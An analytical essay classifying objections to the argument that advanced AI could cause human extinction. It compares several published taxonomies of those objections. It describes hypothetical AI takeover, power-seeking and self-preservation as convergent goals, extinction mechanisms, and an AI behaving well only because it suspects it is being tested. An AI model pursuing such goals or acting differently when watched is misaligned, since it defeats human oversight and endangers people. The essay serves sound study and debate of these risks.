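# Counterarguments to AI extinction risk: how they are classified and what each disputes

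## The argument for extinction risk and what counts as an objection to it

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills every human being. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could improve its own intelligence, with each improvement speeding up the next. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book on how such a machine might threaten humanity. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic were publicly acknowledging a chance that AI kills off humanity within the next decade. A month later Irving (2026), the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute,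 put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

Many well-informed people think the argument for extinction risk is wrong, though not all for the same reason. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The investor Marc Andreessen regards the idea as unfalsifiable speculation. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. To see what each of them disputes, we need to break the argument into parts.

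### The argument in six steps

Proponents divide the argument into premises differently. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) has two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) has three, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) has six. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about the danger for two decades, gives a particularly strong version. Most of their claims fit into the following steps.

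1. People will build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. The superintelligence will pursue goals of its own.
3. Those goals will conflict with human survival.
4. The superintelligence will have the power to prevail.
5. People will not prevent this.
6. The result would be very bad.

The case for step 1 is that nothing obvious stops progress at the human level. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing it better than any human. Some versions of the argument don't require superintelligence. Carlsmith's requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (scientific research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and accurately model what they would gain by holding power over people. An objection specifically to superintelligence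 may therefore not apply to his argument.

In step 2, a system has "goals" if it reliably steers towards an outcome and adjusts its tactics when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, although it has no feelings about chess. MIRI expects any system that can complete long and complicated tasks in the real world to have goals of this kind. Grace also lists a commercial reason to expect them: a system that can take an objective and work out the rest is worth more to its buyer than one that needs a person to do the strategising.

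Two theses of Bostrom's support step 3, and much of the later dispute turns on them. He named both in a 2012 paper.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent system could in principle have no aim beyond counting grains of sand. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not address how likely each one is.

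*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and controls more resources. Bostrom therefore expects many intelligent agents to pursue self-preservation and resources even if they don't value either for its own sake.

Neither thesis establishes step 3 on its own. If developers could reliably give an AI system the goals they wanted, the possibility of a sand-counting superintelligence would not be a reason to worry. Proponents therefore add the claim that developers cannot reliably do this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates part of the difficulty with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. MIRI thinks the difficulty goes beyond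 specifying the right goal, because developers train a neural network until its behaviour looks right, and that process gives them no dependable way to put a particular goal inside it or to check which goal is there.

For step 4, MIRI's lower bound is a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Carlsmith is more cautious. He stresses that a system may seek power and fail to get it, because it needs computing hardware, money, secrecy and often human labour, and because other AI systems may help stop it.

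The six-step list partly obscures a further gap between an AI defeating humanity and an AI killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that extinction needs its own argument, because people live scattered across the planet in very different conditions and some might adapt and survive even an unprecedented disaster. MIRI proposes several mechanisms to fill this gap. An AI might use up the air, water and energy that people live on, eliminate humans because they could build a rival system, or cover the Earth with machinery whose waste heat makes it uninhabitable. Someone who accepts the argument for an AI takeover but doubts all of these mechanisms should reject the claim of extinction and keep most of the rest.

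Step 5 covers everything people might do about the danger. They might solve alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. They might also detect dangerous systems and switch them off, or agree not to build them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe these possibilities, and the possibility that the science of building such systems proves too hard, as layers of protection, any one of which is enough if it holds.

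Most readers will grant step 6 if the outcome is the sudden death of all humans. Carlsmith's argument, however, ends in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He treats the claim that this would be bad as a separate premise and gives it a probability of 95%. The remaining 5% leaves room for the view that the AI systems in charge would create a good future, perhaps because they would be conscious and happy, or because all sufficiently intelligent minds end up valuing similar things. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI might turn out to be right, but he objects to AI systems forcing that arrangement on people who never chose it.

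### Extinction, existential risk and "doom"

*Extinction risk* is the chance that every human dies. *Existential risk* also includes the chance that humanity's prospects are permanently ruined in some other way. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that can include futures in which billions of people are alive.

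Authors differ on how much "existential risk" covers beyond extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four outcomes and count three as existential. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge the broader usage but propose reserving the term primarily for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki focus mainly on whether the loss is permanent.

| Outcome | Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Swoboda and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
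|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: no humans remain | Existential | Existential | Existential |
| Near-extinction: the population falls drastically over thousands of years | Existential | Not existential | Existential if civilisation can never recover |
| Loss of autonomy: people can no longer make meaningful choices or direct their own lives | Existential | Not existential | Existential if permanent |
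| Loss of political control: AI systems govern, but people keep much personal freedom | Not existential | Not existential | Existential if permanent |

The last row matters most for understanding the objections. If AI systems made all the large decisions in a comfortable world and humans could never take them back, Sienicki and Sienicki would call that an existential catastrophe, and the other two groups would not. They could differ on this even if they all agreed on how likely such a world is.

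The same problem affects *P(doom)*, the shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Time spans also vary, since Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have a few thousand years in mind.

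Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...", in words quoted by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90%. These figures often appear side by side, but they are estimates of different things. Amodei's event is broader, since a civilisation can go catastrophically wrong without everyone dying. MIRI's figure applies only if governments make no aggressive policy response in the near term. A person could accept MIRI's 90%, think it 80% likely that governments will successfully halt development, and arrive at an overall chance of about 18%, which is inside Amodei's range. Amodei and MIRI surely disagree about a good deal, but the gap between their figures is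 a poor measure of how much.

Similar numbers can mislead in the same way. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. The figure is close to the lower end of Amodei's range, but it describes a far more extreme event.

### Denying a step and doubting it

If the conclusion depends on each of the six steps, one false step is enough to defeat it. For example, if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, it doesn't matter how hostile one would have been. An objector can attack the weakest step and ignore the others, and in this respect has an easier job than someone defending the argument.

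Doubting a step in the argument lowers the probability of the conclusion but does not bring it to zero. Carlsmith gives only 40% to his premise that building safe versions of these systems will be much harder than building unsafe ones that are still tempting to deploy. He also gives 40% to the premise that misaligned AI systems, having already caused enormous damage, would go on to disempower all of humanity. He thinks each of these two steps is more likely to fail than to hold, even granting the steps before it. He still reached an overall estimate of about 5% by 2070, later revised to more than 10%, and called the chance "disturbingly substantive". Someone who says that a step is "probably false" may therefore not be disagreeing with Carlsmith.

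Pointing out a gap in the argument is weaker still. A gap shows that the proponents have not yet justified their conclusion, but it gives no reason to think the conclusion is false. Grace, who has compiled a long list of such gaps, warns that a gap "is not necessarily unfillable" and expects that some of hers have answers.

Even a decisive refutation of one step undermines only the arguments that use it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes several that don't require an AI to pursue its own goals. In one, AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. In another, it intensifies competition between people until it produces an outcome nobody wanted. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk as a whole because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.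 Carlsmith regards his estimate as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false. Still, a good objection to one argument can weaken several, since AI Impacts concedes that many of its ten cover the same scenarios in different words.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want to shift the burden of proof to sceptics, who should explain how humanity survives and not only criticise accounts of its destruction. Sienicki and Sienicki instead require separate evidence for every transition from the first failure to the final catastrophe. Both demands seem fair if they are applied to the right claims. Anyone who claims that extinction is likely needs support for every step, while anyone who claims that the risk is negligible needs to be very confident that some protection will hold. A list of weaknesses in the other side's case does not provide that confidence.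 There is a wide range of opinion between these two claims, and many critics of the argument fall within it.

For the same reason, an objection to the claim that doom is likely may not count against the claim that the risk is worth acting on. The 2023 statement called for making the risk of extinction "a global priority" but gave no probability. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) separates the two claims. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI predict that building superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone on Earth. Kraus doubts they have shown that alignment is as hard as they claim, that a misaligned AI would win, or that society would drift towards superintelligence without reacting. He adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

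### Three targets for an objection

The most familiar objections are to a *step* of the argument, and five are common enough to need names. Feasibility doubt (step 1) is the view that superintelligence is impossible or far away. Motive doubt (steps 2 and 3) is the view that advanced AI would not act on goals whose pursuit harms humanity. Power doubt (step 4) is the view that superior intelligence would not be enough to destroy or overpower humanity. Alignment optimism (step 5) is the expectation that people will make advanced AI safe in time. Successionism (step 6) is the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity.

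Other critics object to the reasoning as a whole. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 paper that breaks public statements about AI risk into premises, reconstructs Andreessen as arguing that the case for extinction risk makes no testable prediction, and that it contradicts itself by imagining machines clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. If the first complaint is right, it doesn't matter which step is weakest. A commenter on MIRI's *The problem*, as posted on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a milder complaint of the same type, that the stated steps might all be true and the conclusion still not follow, because important steps are missing.

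The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a canonical version of the argument, with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* answers that people who expect disaster reached that view by weighing many separate pieces of evidence, not by a tidy deduction, and that the numbered version exists to organise discussion. This is an honest description of how people form beliefs, but it means that a critic who refutes a premise may be told that the premise was never the main reason for the belief.

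A reader can also object to the proposed response to the risk. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and Irving wants to pause AI development now. A reader could accept all six steps but oppose a ban as unenforceable, or doubt most of the steps but still favour a pause as a precaution with few downsides. Another objection of this kind is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. It concerns where people should direct their attention, so it could be correct even if the extinction risk were high.

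Critics rarely keep different kinds of objection separate. In remarks to *El País* in April 2024, which Swoboda and colleagues reproduce, Mitchell made three kinds within four sentences. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and complained that the focus on existential threats takes attention from more important things. The first is a judgement of probability, the second a doubt about the system's motives, and the third an objection to priorities. Evidence about how AI systems acquire their goals would bear on the first two but leave the third largely unaffected.

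## How published lists and taxonomies group the objections

Several writers have tried to organize the dozens of objections to the case for AI extinction risk. Their lists share many objections, and most include the idea that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. The lists differ mainly in how they group the objections. Some writers group them by the step of the argument that each one rejects, others by the mistake they think the objector is making, and one by the questions that remain open. The grouping affects which objections a reader sees together and which ones the reader doesn't see.

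### Sorting by the step an objector rejects

The clearest example is *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on LessWrong by a writer who goes by the name Odd anon. Odd anon imagines a person who accepts the usual argument up to some point and then departs from it. This gives five classes, each with a nickname:

- "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is not coming, or not for a very long time (feasibility doubt).
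- "How-skeptics" think it could not take over or destroy the world (power doubt).
- "Why-skeptics" think it would not want to (motive doubt).
- "Solvabilists" think people will solve the problem before it is too late (alignment optimism).
- "Anthropociders" think a takeover by unaligned AI would be a good thing (successionism).

The reasons within a class can have little in common. Under motive doubt, Odd anon lists an AI that discovers objective moral truths and acts on them, an AI that behaves well because it suspects its makers are still testing it, and an AI that leaves Earth to pursue its goals elsewhere. A philosopher who believes the first may find the other two absurd. They are grouped together only because each would defeat the same step of the argument. The scheme is therefore good for working out what follows if an objection is right, but less helpful for finding out whether it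 is right. An experiment on how AI systems behave under testing, for example, would provide some evidence about the second reason and almost none about the first.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, uses a similar idea. He pictures the argument as a "Doom Train" that runs to the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity, and he asks his guests where they get off. At the Manifest conference in June 2025 he used eleven stops:

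1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at all significant cognitive tasks, is not coming soon.
2. AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence.
3. AI will not be a physical threat.
4. Greater intelligence brings moral goodness.
5. The process for developing AI is safe.
6. AI capabilities will grow at a manageable pace.
7. AI will not try to conquer the universe.
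8. "Superalignment", the task of aligning a superintelligence, is tractable.
9. Peace will follow once someone solves superalignment.
10. An unaligned superintelligence will spare us.
11. The case for doom rests on bad reasoning about what we can know.

Shapira claims that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of these. In another episode he listed 83 stops, so the number of objections depends heavily on how finely one divides them.

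The eleven stops differ in strength, and some depend on or overlap with others. If AI could never be a physical threat, that would come close to refuting the argument on its own. Stop 9 is much weaker. Peace might well follow a solution to superalignment, but only if someone finds the solution, so anyone who relies on stop 9 needs stop 8 as well. Stop 1 only postpones the danger. Stops 5 and 6 overlap, because a manageable pace matters chiefly for the time it gives a safety process to work. The train can still be a useful way to start a conversation, but we can't treat its stops as eleven independent objections. Shapira himself calls multiplying probabilities across the stops "fraught with peril".

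Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne derive their classes from the argument itself rather than from what critics have said. They describe four "survival stories", two for each way one of the argument's two premises could fail. The first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, fails if the science proves too hard (a *technical plateau*) or if humanity bans the research (a *cultural plateau*). The second fails if the goals of AI systems keep them from destroying humanity (*alignment*) or if people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so (*oversight*).

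Each story faces a different obstacle. Recent progress, and the talent and money behind it, count against a technical plateau. A cultural plateau requires the whole world to agree to a ban, even though every party would like the benefits of advanced AI. Scarce resources and human plans to keep AI systems under control give those systems reasons for conflict with us, which makes alignment hard to expect. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but a safety mechanism can only be so reliable.

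This scheme is practically useful because it connects each kind of optimism with a plan, which shows how two people who both expect humanity to survive could disagree widely about what to do. A person who counts on a technical plateau doesn't need to do much. Those who hope for a cultural plateau should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the alignment story favours cooperating with AI systems so that they are happy to coexist with us, and the oversight story favours preventing accidents and monitoring suspect systems.

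However, a survival story is not quite the same as an objection. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, so it is in effect working for a cultural plateau. Its research leaders accept that a ban would save us, but they don't see this as a reason to relax, and they still expect extinction if governments do not step in.

The four stories also blur two distinctions that matter for sorting objections. The alignment story covers both people who expect AI to be benign by default and people who think making it benign will take years of difficult engineering, since either way the AI's goals are harmless. There is also no separate story for critics who say that a superintelligence still couldn't defeat humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define "extremely powerful" systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten human survival, so by their definition these critics are saying that AI never becomes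 extremely powerful. The nearest story is a technical plateau, but these critics may think the science is going very well.

### Sorting by the supposed mistake

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, offers what he believes is the first taxonomy of objections specifically to AI risk. He is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and he draws on earlier lists, including Alan Turing's list of objections to thinking machines. He sorts 35 named objections into six categories:

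- *Priorities* (5 objections): superintelligence is too far away, or something else is more important.
- *Technical* (13): superintelligence is impossible, AI has no body and so can't hurt us, or we can always turn it off.
- *AI safety* (5): it is too early for safety research, or AI can never be safe.
- *Ethical* (4): a superintelligence would be benevolent, or we should let the smarter beings win.
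- *Biased* (6): most AI researchers are not worried, or the people who worry don't write code.
- *Miscellaneous* (2, plus "other arguments"): the problem will solve itself, or regulation will take care of it.

Most of these categories describe the subject of an objection, which has some odd effects. Yampolskiy puts the view that superintelligence is far away under priorities and the view that it is impossible under technical objections, although many people hold a mixture of the two. His AI safety category contains objections to doing safety research, which need not dispute the risk. For example, someone who thinks AI can never be safe has more reason than most to worry.

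The "biased" category follows a different principle, since its label refers to the objector's state of mind. One of its entries, that most AI researchers are not worried, is a factual claim that a survey could test. If true, it would be at least some evidence against the risk, whatever led people to mention it.

Yampolskiy classifies the objectors as well as their objections. He thinks some lack expertise and others have the wrong kind, because skill in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety. Others have careers or stock options that depend on AI development, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies that played down the harm from their products. He calls self-described sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and accepts that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, which nobody can yet test. Even so, his definition of "AI risk denial"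 includes unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, and he wrote the paper partly to suggest ways to reduce scepticism among AI researchers.

A longer survey with nearly the same title goes further in this direction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Apart from a miscellaneous section, they have nine headings, which I shorten here only in the sense of giving each a plain name:

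- *Time*: the danger is too far off to matter now.
- *Uncertainty*: we don't fully understand something, so we needn't worry about it.
- *Priority*: something else deserves the attention.
- *Impossibility*: AI will never be able to do the dangerous thing.
- *Control*: people will stay in charge, or people are the real danger.
- *Faith*: everything will work out, or there is no point in trying.
- *Negative anthropocentricism*: some necessary quality belongs only to humans.
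- *Gatekeeping*: only certain experts are fit to judge.
- *History*: past technologies turned out well, so this one will too.

Some of these are real patterns of bad reasoning. One of the survey's good examples is the inference from "nobody can predict when superintelligence will arrive" to "it will not arrive soon". But a scheme that sorts objections by their errors has no place for a correct objection. Under the survey's heading, any argument that AI will lack some dangerous ability counts as an "illusion" before it is discussed.

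The classification of a view held by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows a drawback of this grouping. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy place his view that things have a 90% chance of going well by default among the illusions about time. That view leaves up to a 10% chance of things going badly, which is close to the revised estimate of Carlsmith, who argues for taking the risk seriously. Shah reasons that AI systems are likely to fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is not necessarily true and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case, but both points are compatible with Shah's estimate.

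Yampolskiy's comparison with climate change denial has a similar problem. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy acknowledge that scientists can make measurements and predictions about the climate with more confidence than about AI. The weaker the evidence for a consensus, the less we can infer about a person's reasoning from their disagreement with it.

The survey also gives a reason for caution about declaring a whole list of objections refuted. Suppose people hear the arguments for AI risk one at a time and stop listening at the first one that fails to convince them. Believers will then notice that almost everyone who knows the reply to a particular objection considers the objection false, even if it is a good one, because many of the people who found it convincing left before they heard the reply. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest that this may explain why weak sceptical arguments remain so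 prominent in public. It could also explain why those arguments look so weak to the people who collect them.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell has a simpler scheme, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Russell divides technical audiences' first reactions to the risk into three types. *Denial* is the claim that the problem can't be real. *Deflection* is the claim that the problem is real but we shouldn't try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. An *instant solution* is a quick fix, such as putting the AI in a box or merging with the machines.

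Russell allows that some of the denials are substantive and that some of the quick fixes come close to identifying the true nature of the problem, although his labels sound dismissive. His scheme clearly separates people who doubt the danger from people who accept it but oppose working on it. But his denial category is too broad, because it includes both critics who think superintelligence is impossible and critics who expect it next year and think it will be kind.

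### Sorting by open question

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compiled *The Crux List* when GPT-4 was a leading model. It collects a very large number of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's estimate of the risk, and doesn't sort people into classes. The cruxes include whether intelligence is a big advantage, whether AGI systems will necessarily be agents with goals, and whether an early accident would lead governments to act. Others concern method, such as whether doubt about a story with many steps entitles you to multiply the probabilities of the steps together.

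Mowshowitz concludes from the length of his list that "there is no compact central disagreement". People disagree about many things that affect one another, and each person stresses different ones.

The debate as a whole seems to have no compact central disagreement. Odd anon's post, partly inspired by *The Crux List*, shows that people leave the argument at only a few places, but that there are many separate disputes at each one. Power doubt alone includes disputes over whether advanced nanotechnology is possible, how far an AI could manipulate people, how hard robotics is, and whether a large group of humans can match a smaller number of more intelligent machines. Someone who changes her mind about robotics may still be a power doubter because of her views on manipulation. But Odd anon also observes that many sceptics rely on a clear position on a single sub-issue, so a conversation with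 one of them could have a compact central disagreement.

Because questions don't assume an answer, both sides can use the list, though it isn't perfectly neutral. Mowshowitz chose the questions from his own uncertainties and from disagreements with his perspective, and in his section on alignment he gives far more space to reasons for failure than to reasons for success. He also warns that many questions of the form "how likely is it that X happens?" come from hopeful thinking, in which people start with a good outcome and reason backwards to find a path to it. He prefers to start with a scenario and ask what happens next. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also work backwards from survival, but they do it to expose the assumptions that optimists make, which is a reasonable use of the method.

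Other work from 2025 and 2026 is more selective. Swoboda and colleagues (March 2026) reconstruct three arguments from the public debate: the Distraction Argument, an argument from human frailty, and an argument that there will be checkpoints at which people can intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki answer objections worded roughly as people state them, such as "AI is just software" and "AI has no body". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk, which makes it a useful corrective to surveys that examine only sceptics' mistakes.

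### The schemes compared

The table shows where each full scheme puts the main families of objection. The alignment optimism column also includes other ways people might prevent a disaster, such as a ban or an off switch. "None" means the scheme has no clear place for the view.

| Scheme | Feasibility doubt | Motive doubt | Power doubt | Alignment optimism and other prevention | Successionism | Benefits justify the risk | Objections to reasoning or priority |
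|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd anon | Fizzlers | Why-skeptics | How-skeptics | Solvabilists; How-skeptics (off switches) | Anthropociders | None | Fizzlers ("outside view") |
| Shapira | Stops 1, 2 | Stops 4, 7, 10 | Stop 3 | Stops 5, 6, 8, 9 | None | None | Stop 11 |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Technical plateau | Alignment | None, by definition | Cultural plateau; alignment; oversight | None | None | None |
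| Yampolskiy | Priorities; technical | Technical; ethical | Technical | Technical; miscellaneous | Ethical | None | Priorities; AI safety; biased |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | Time; uncertainty; impossibility | Faith; anthropocentricism | Control; anthropocentricism | Control; faith; history | Faith | Faith | Priority; gatekeeping; miscellaneous |
| Russell | Denial | Denial | Denial | Instant solutions | None | None | Deflection |
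| Mowshowitz | Questions on timelines and self-improvement | Questions on agency and default alignment | Questions on intelligence and physical abilities | Questions on alignment, shutdown and regulation | Questions on whether AI can be a source of value | None | Questions on how to reason about the future |

Successionism is missing from several rows because the Doom Train and the survival stories concern whether a disaster will happen. A successionist may agree that AI will replace humanity and dispute only whether that would be bad.

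### Overlaps, gaps and mixed views

None of these schemes puts every objection in exactly one class, as a good classification would, and the objectors are even harder to sort. Odd anon cites a UK poll that asked people why they put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Of these people, 61% expected something else to destroy civilisation first, 35% did not believe AI would want to defeat humanity, and 34% did not believe it would be able to. The figures add up to 130%, so many people must have given more than one reason.

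The most popular answer in that poll fits the taxonomy worst. Odd anon calls the people who give it "Apocalyptists" and files them under the Fizzlers, next to people who think machines can never be intelligent. This is strictly correct, since a civilisation that collapses in a nuclear war will not go on to build a superintelligence. But an Apocalyptist may have no doubts about the technology. Apocalyptists think AI is less likely to cause extinction only because they think another catastrophe is more likely to do so first.

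The Fizzlers class also contains what Odd anon calls the "outside view", judging a prediction by how similar predictions have fared. Most people who announce that the world is about to change tremendously turn out to be wrong. Odd anon adds the suspicion that companies talk about doom to attract investment and researchers do so to attract funding. These objections concern whether we should trust the argument at all, and would apply to claims about an AI's motives or powers as much as to claims about when it will arrive. They are classed with the Fizzlers only because a scheme based on steps has no better category for them.

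People who combine several partial doubts are also hard to classify, because Odd anon requires each position to refute the case for AI risk by itself. For example, someone might think that superintelligence is fairly far away and that alignment is fairly easy. Neither belief refutes the case alone, but together they might leave enough time to solve the problem. Odd anon gives a similar example and accepts that weaker versions of the positions can combine.

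Two readers of the post doubted that AI would cause extinction but accepted that it could be unsafe. One rejected only the claim that mass extinction is highly probable, because it depends on so many assumptions. The other said that the list did not include his view. He expected people to cause serious calamities by giving AI dangerous instructions, but he thought of AI as a tool that doesn't "want" anything in the human sense and saw no reason to expect it to exterminate life systematically.

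The scenario in which an AI takes over but keeps humans alive is even harder to classify. A reader suggested that an AI might preserve people to prove to aliens that it is friendly, or to use them in research. Odd anon replied that this falls partway between motive doubt and successionism, and that such gaps come from trying to divide the positions into groups that don't overlap. Odd anon added that many people would still call the outcome doom.

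The other schemes classify this case according to what they count as a disaster. Shapira would place it at stop 10, since an unaligned superintelligence has spared us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would call it survival only if people kept their autonomy. Mowshowitz begins his list with such questions, including whether it is a catastrophe if AI preserves humanity using few resources and takes most of the universe's resources for itself. He mentions an online thread in which people disagreed strongly about most of 20 such scenarios. The view is therefore an objection to the claim of extinction, but not necessarily to that of existential risk.

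The most important gap is the view that the benefits of advanced AI justify the risk. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still want to build superintelligence quickly, because it might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. This person accepts every step of the argument at roughly the probability that Carlsmith first gave it, so a scheme that classifies objections by where they depart from the argument can't include their view. The closest entry in Odd anon's post is the successionist idea that the moral value of creating superintelligence outweighs the loss of humanity, but this person wants humans to survive and enjoy the cures.

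Yampolskiy's list includes an ethical objection called "Let's Gamble". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's 2023 survey describes the gamble as the hope that we will get a neutral or beneficial superintelligence by pure chance, without mentioning there what we would win. They discuss the argument from benefits elsewhere, treating it as an assumption of faith, and their introduction describes the belief that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks as a mark of "denialism". They reply that the risks may instead outweigh the benefits, and that research can continue alongside work on safety. Neither point addresses how large a risk the benefits could justify.

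## The view that superintelligence is impossible or far away

Someone who calls superintelligence a fantasy may mean any of four quite different things:

- Intelligence is not a single quantity, so nothing can have vastly more of it than we do.
- Machines lack something essential, such as a living body, consciousness or common sense.
- Intelligence has a ceiling, and the ceiling is near the human level.
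- Progress will stall, or will take many decades.

The claim about a single quantity is conceptual because it depends on what we mean by "intelligence". The claims about a ceiling and about slow progress are forecasts, so evidence can count against them. The claim that machines lack something usually combines a theory about minds with a prediction about what machines will fail to do. A person can accept some of these four claims and reject others. For example, someone could consistently believe that no machine will ever be conscious and that machines will outperform us at everything by 2030.

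### Whether there is one quantity to exceed

"Intelligence" covers learning, reasoning, language, creativity and other abilities. Chalmers has discussed the worry that these abilities don't combine into a single quantity, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne present this worry as a reason to suspect that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent. On this view, AI could overtake people at one well-defined task after another without ever becoming more intelligent than people overall.

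Current AI systems give the worry some support. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable by three points in software engineering. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each subject.

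However, the argument for extinction risk doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. We can check whether an AI system is superintelligent task by task, without adding up the results. Speed also matters. Bostrom imagines a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster, so it would do more than 30,000 years of human thinking every second. We would find it very hard to compete with such a being, even though its individual thoughts would be no cleverer than ours.

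The conceptual objection does succeed against the narrower claim that a machine will be "a thousand times more intelligent" than a human, because that claim has no clear meaning without a unit of intelligence.

### What machines might lack

To dispute extinction risk on the grounds that superintelligence is impossible or far away, an argument has to show that machines lack some ingredient and that nothing can be dangerously capable without it. Thorstad (2024) names several writers in *Against the singularity hypothesis* who doubt that AI will reach human-level intelligence soon, including J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith.

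Lucas relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mind can do something that no machine can. The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a large neural network, or about their own mind.

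Dreyfus held that expertise rests on bodily know-how and a feel for what matters in a situation, which no list of rules can capture. This was a good criticism of the programs of his day, which followed explicit rules. Modern neural networks learn from examples, and much of what they learn is equally hard to put into rules.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough for a computer to emulate it. Even if they are right, a machine can do intellectual work without emulating a brain, just as Stockfish beats every human at chess without modelling how a grandmaster thinks.

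Consciousness has even less bearing on the danger. If an unconscious system designed a virus, the virus would be just as deadly.

The strongest evidence against a missing ingredient is the original research AI models have done. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Lucas could still keep his thesis about the nature of the mind, since none of this shows that machines understand mathematics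 the way people do, but he could no longer use it to predict that machines won't do original mathematics.

### A ceiling near the human level

Computers passed the best humans at chess decades ago, so human ability cannot be a ceiling for AI on every task. Such a ceiling is more plausible for systems that learn from people. Today's language models begin by learning to predict human writing, and once they have absorbed what people know, there may be little left to copy. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention the related concern that human data will run out and that models will fail to learn from text produced by other models.

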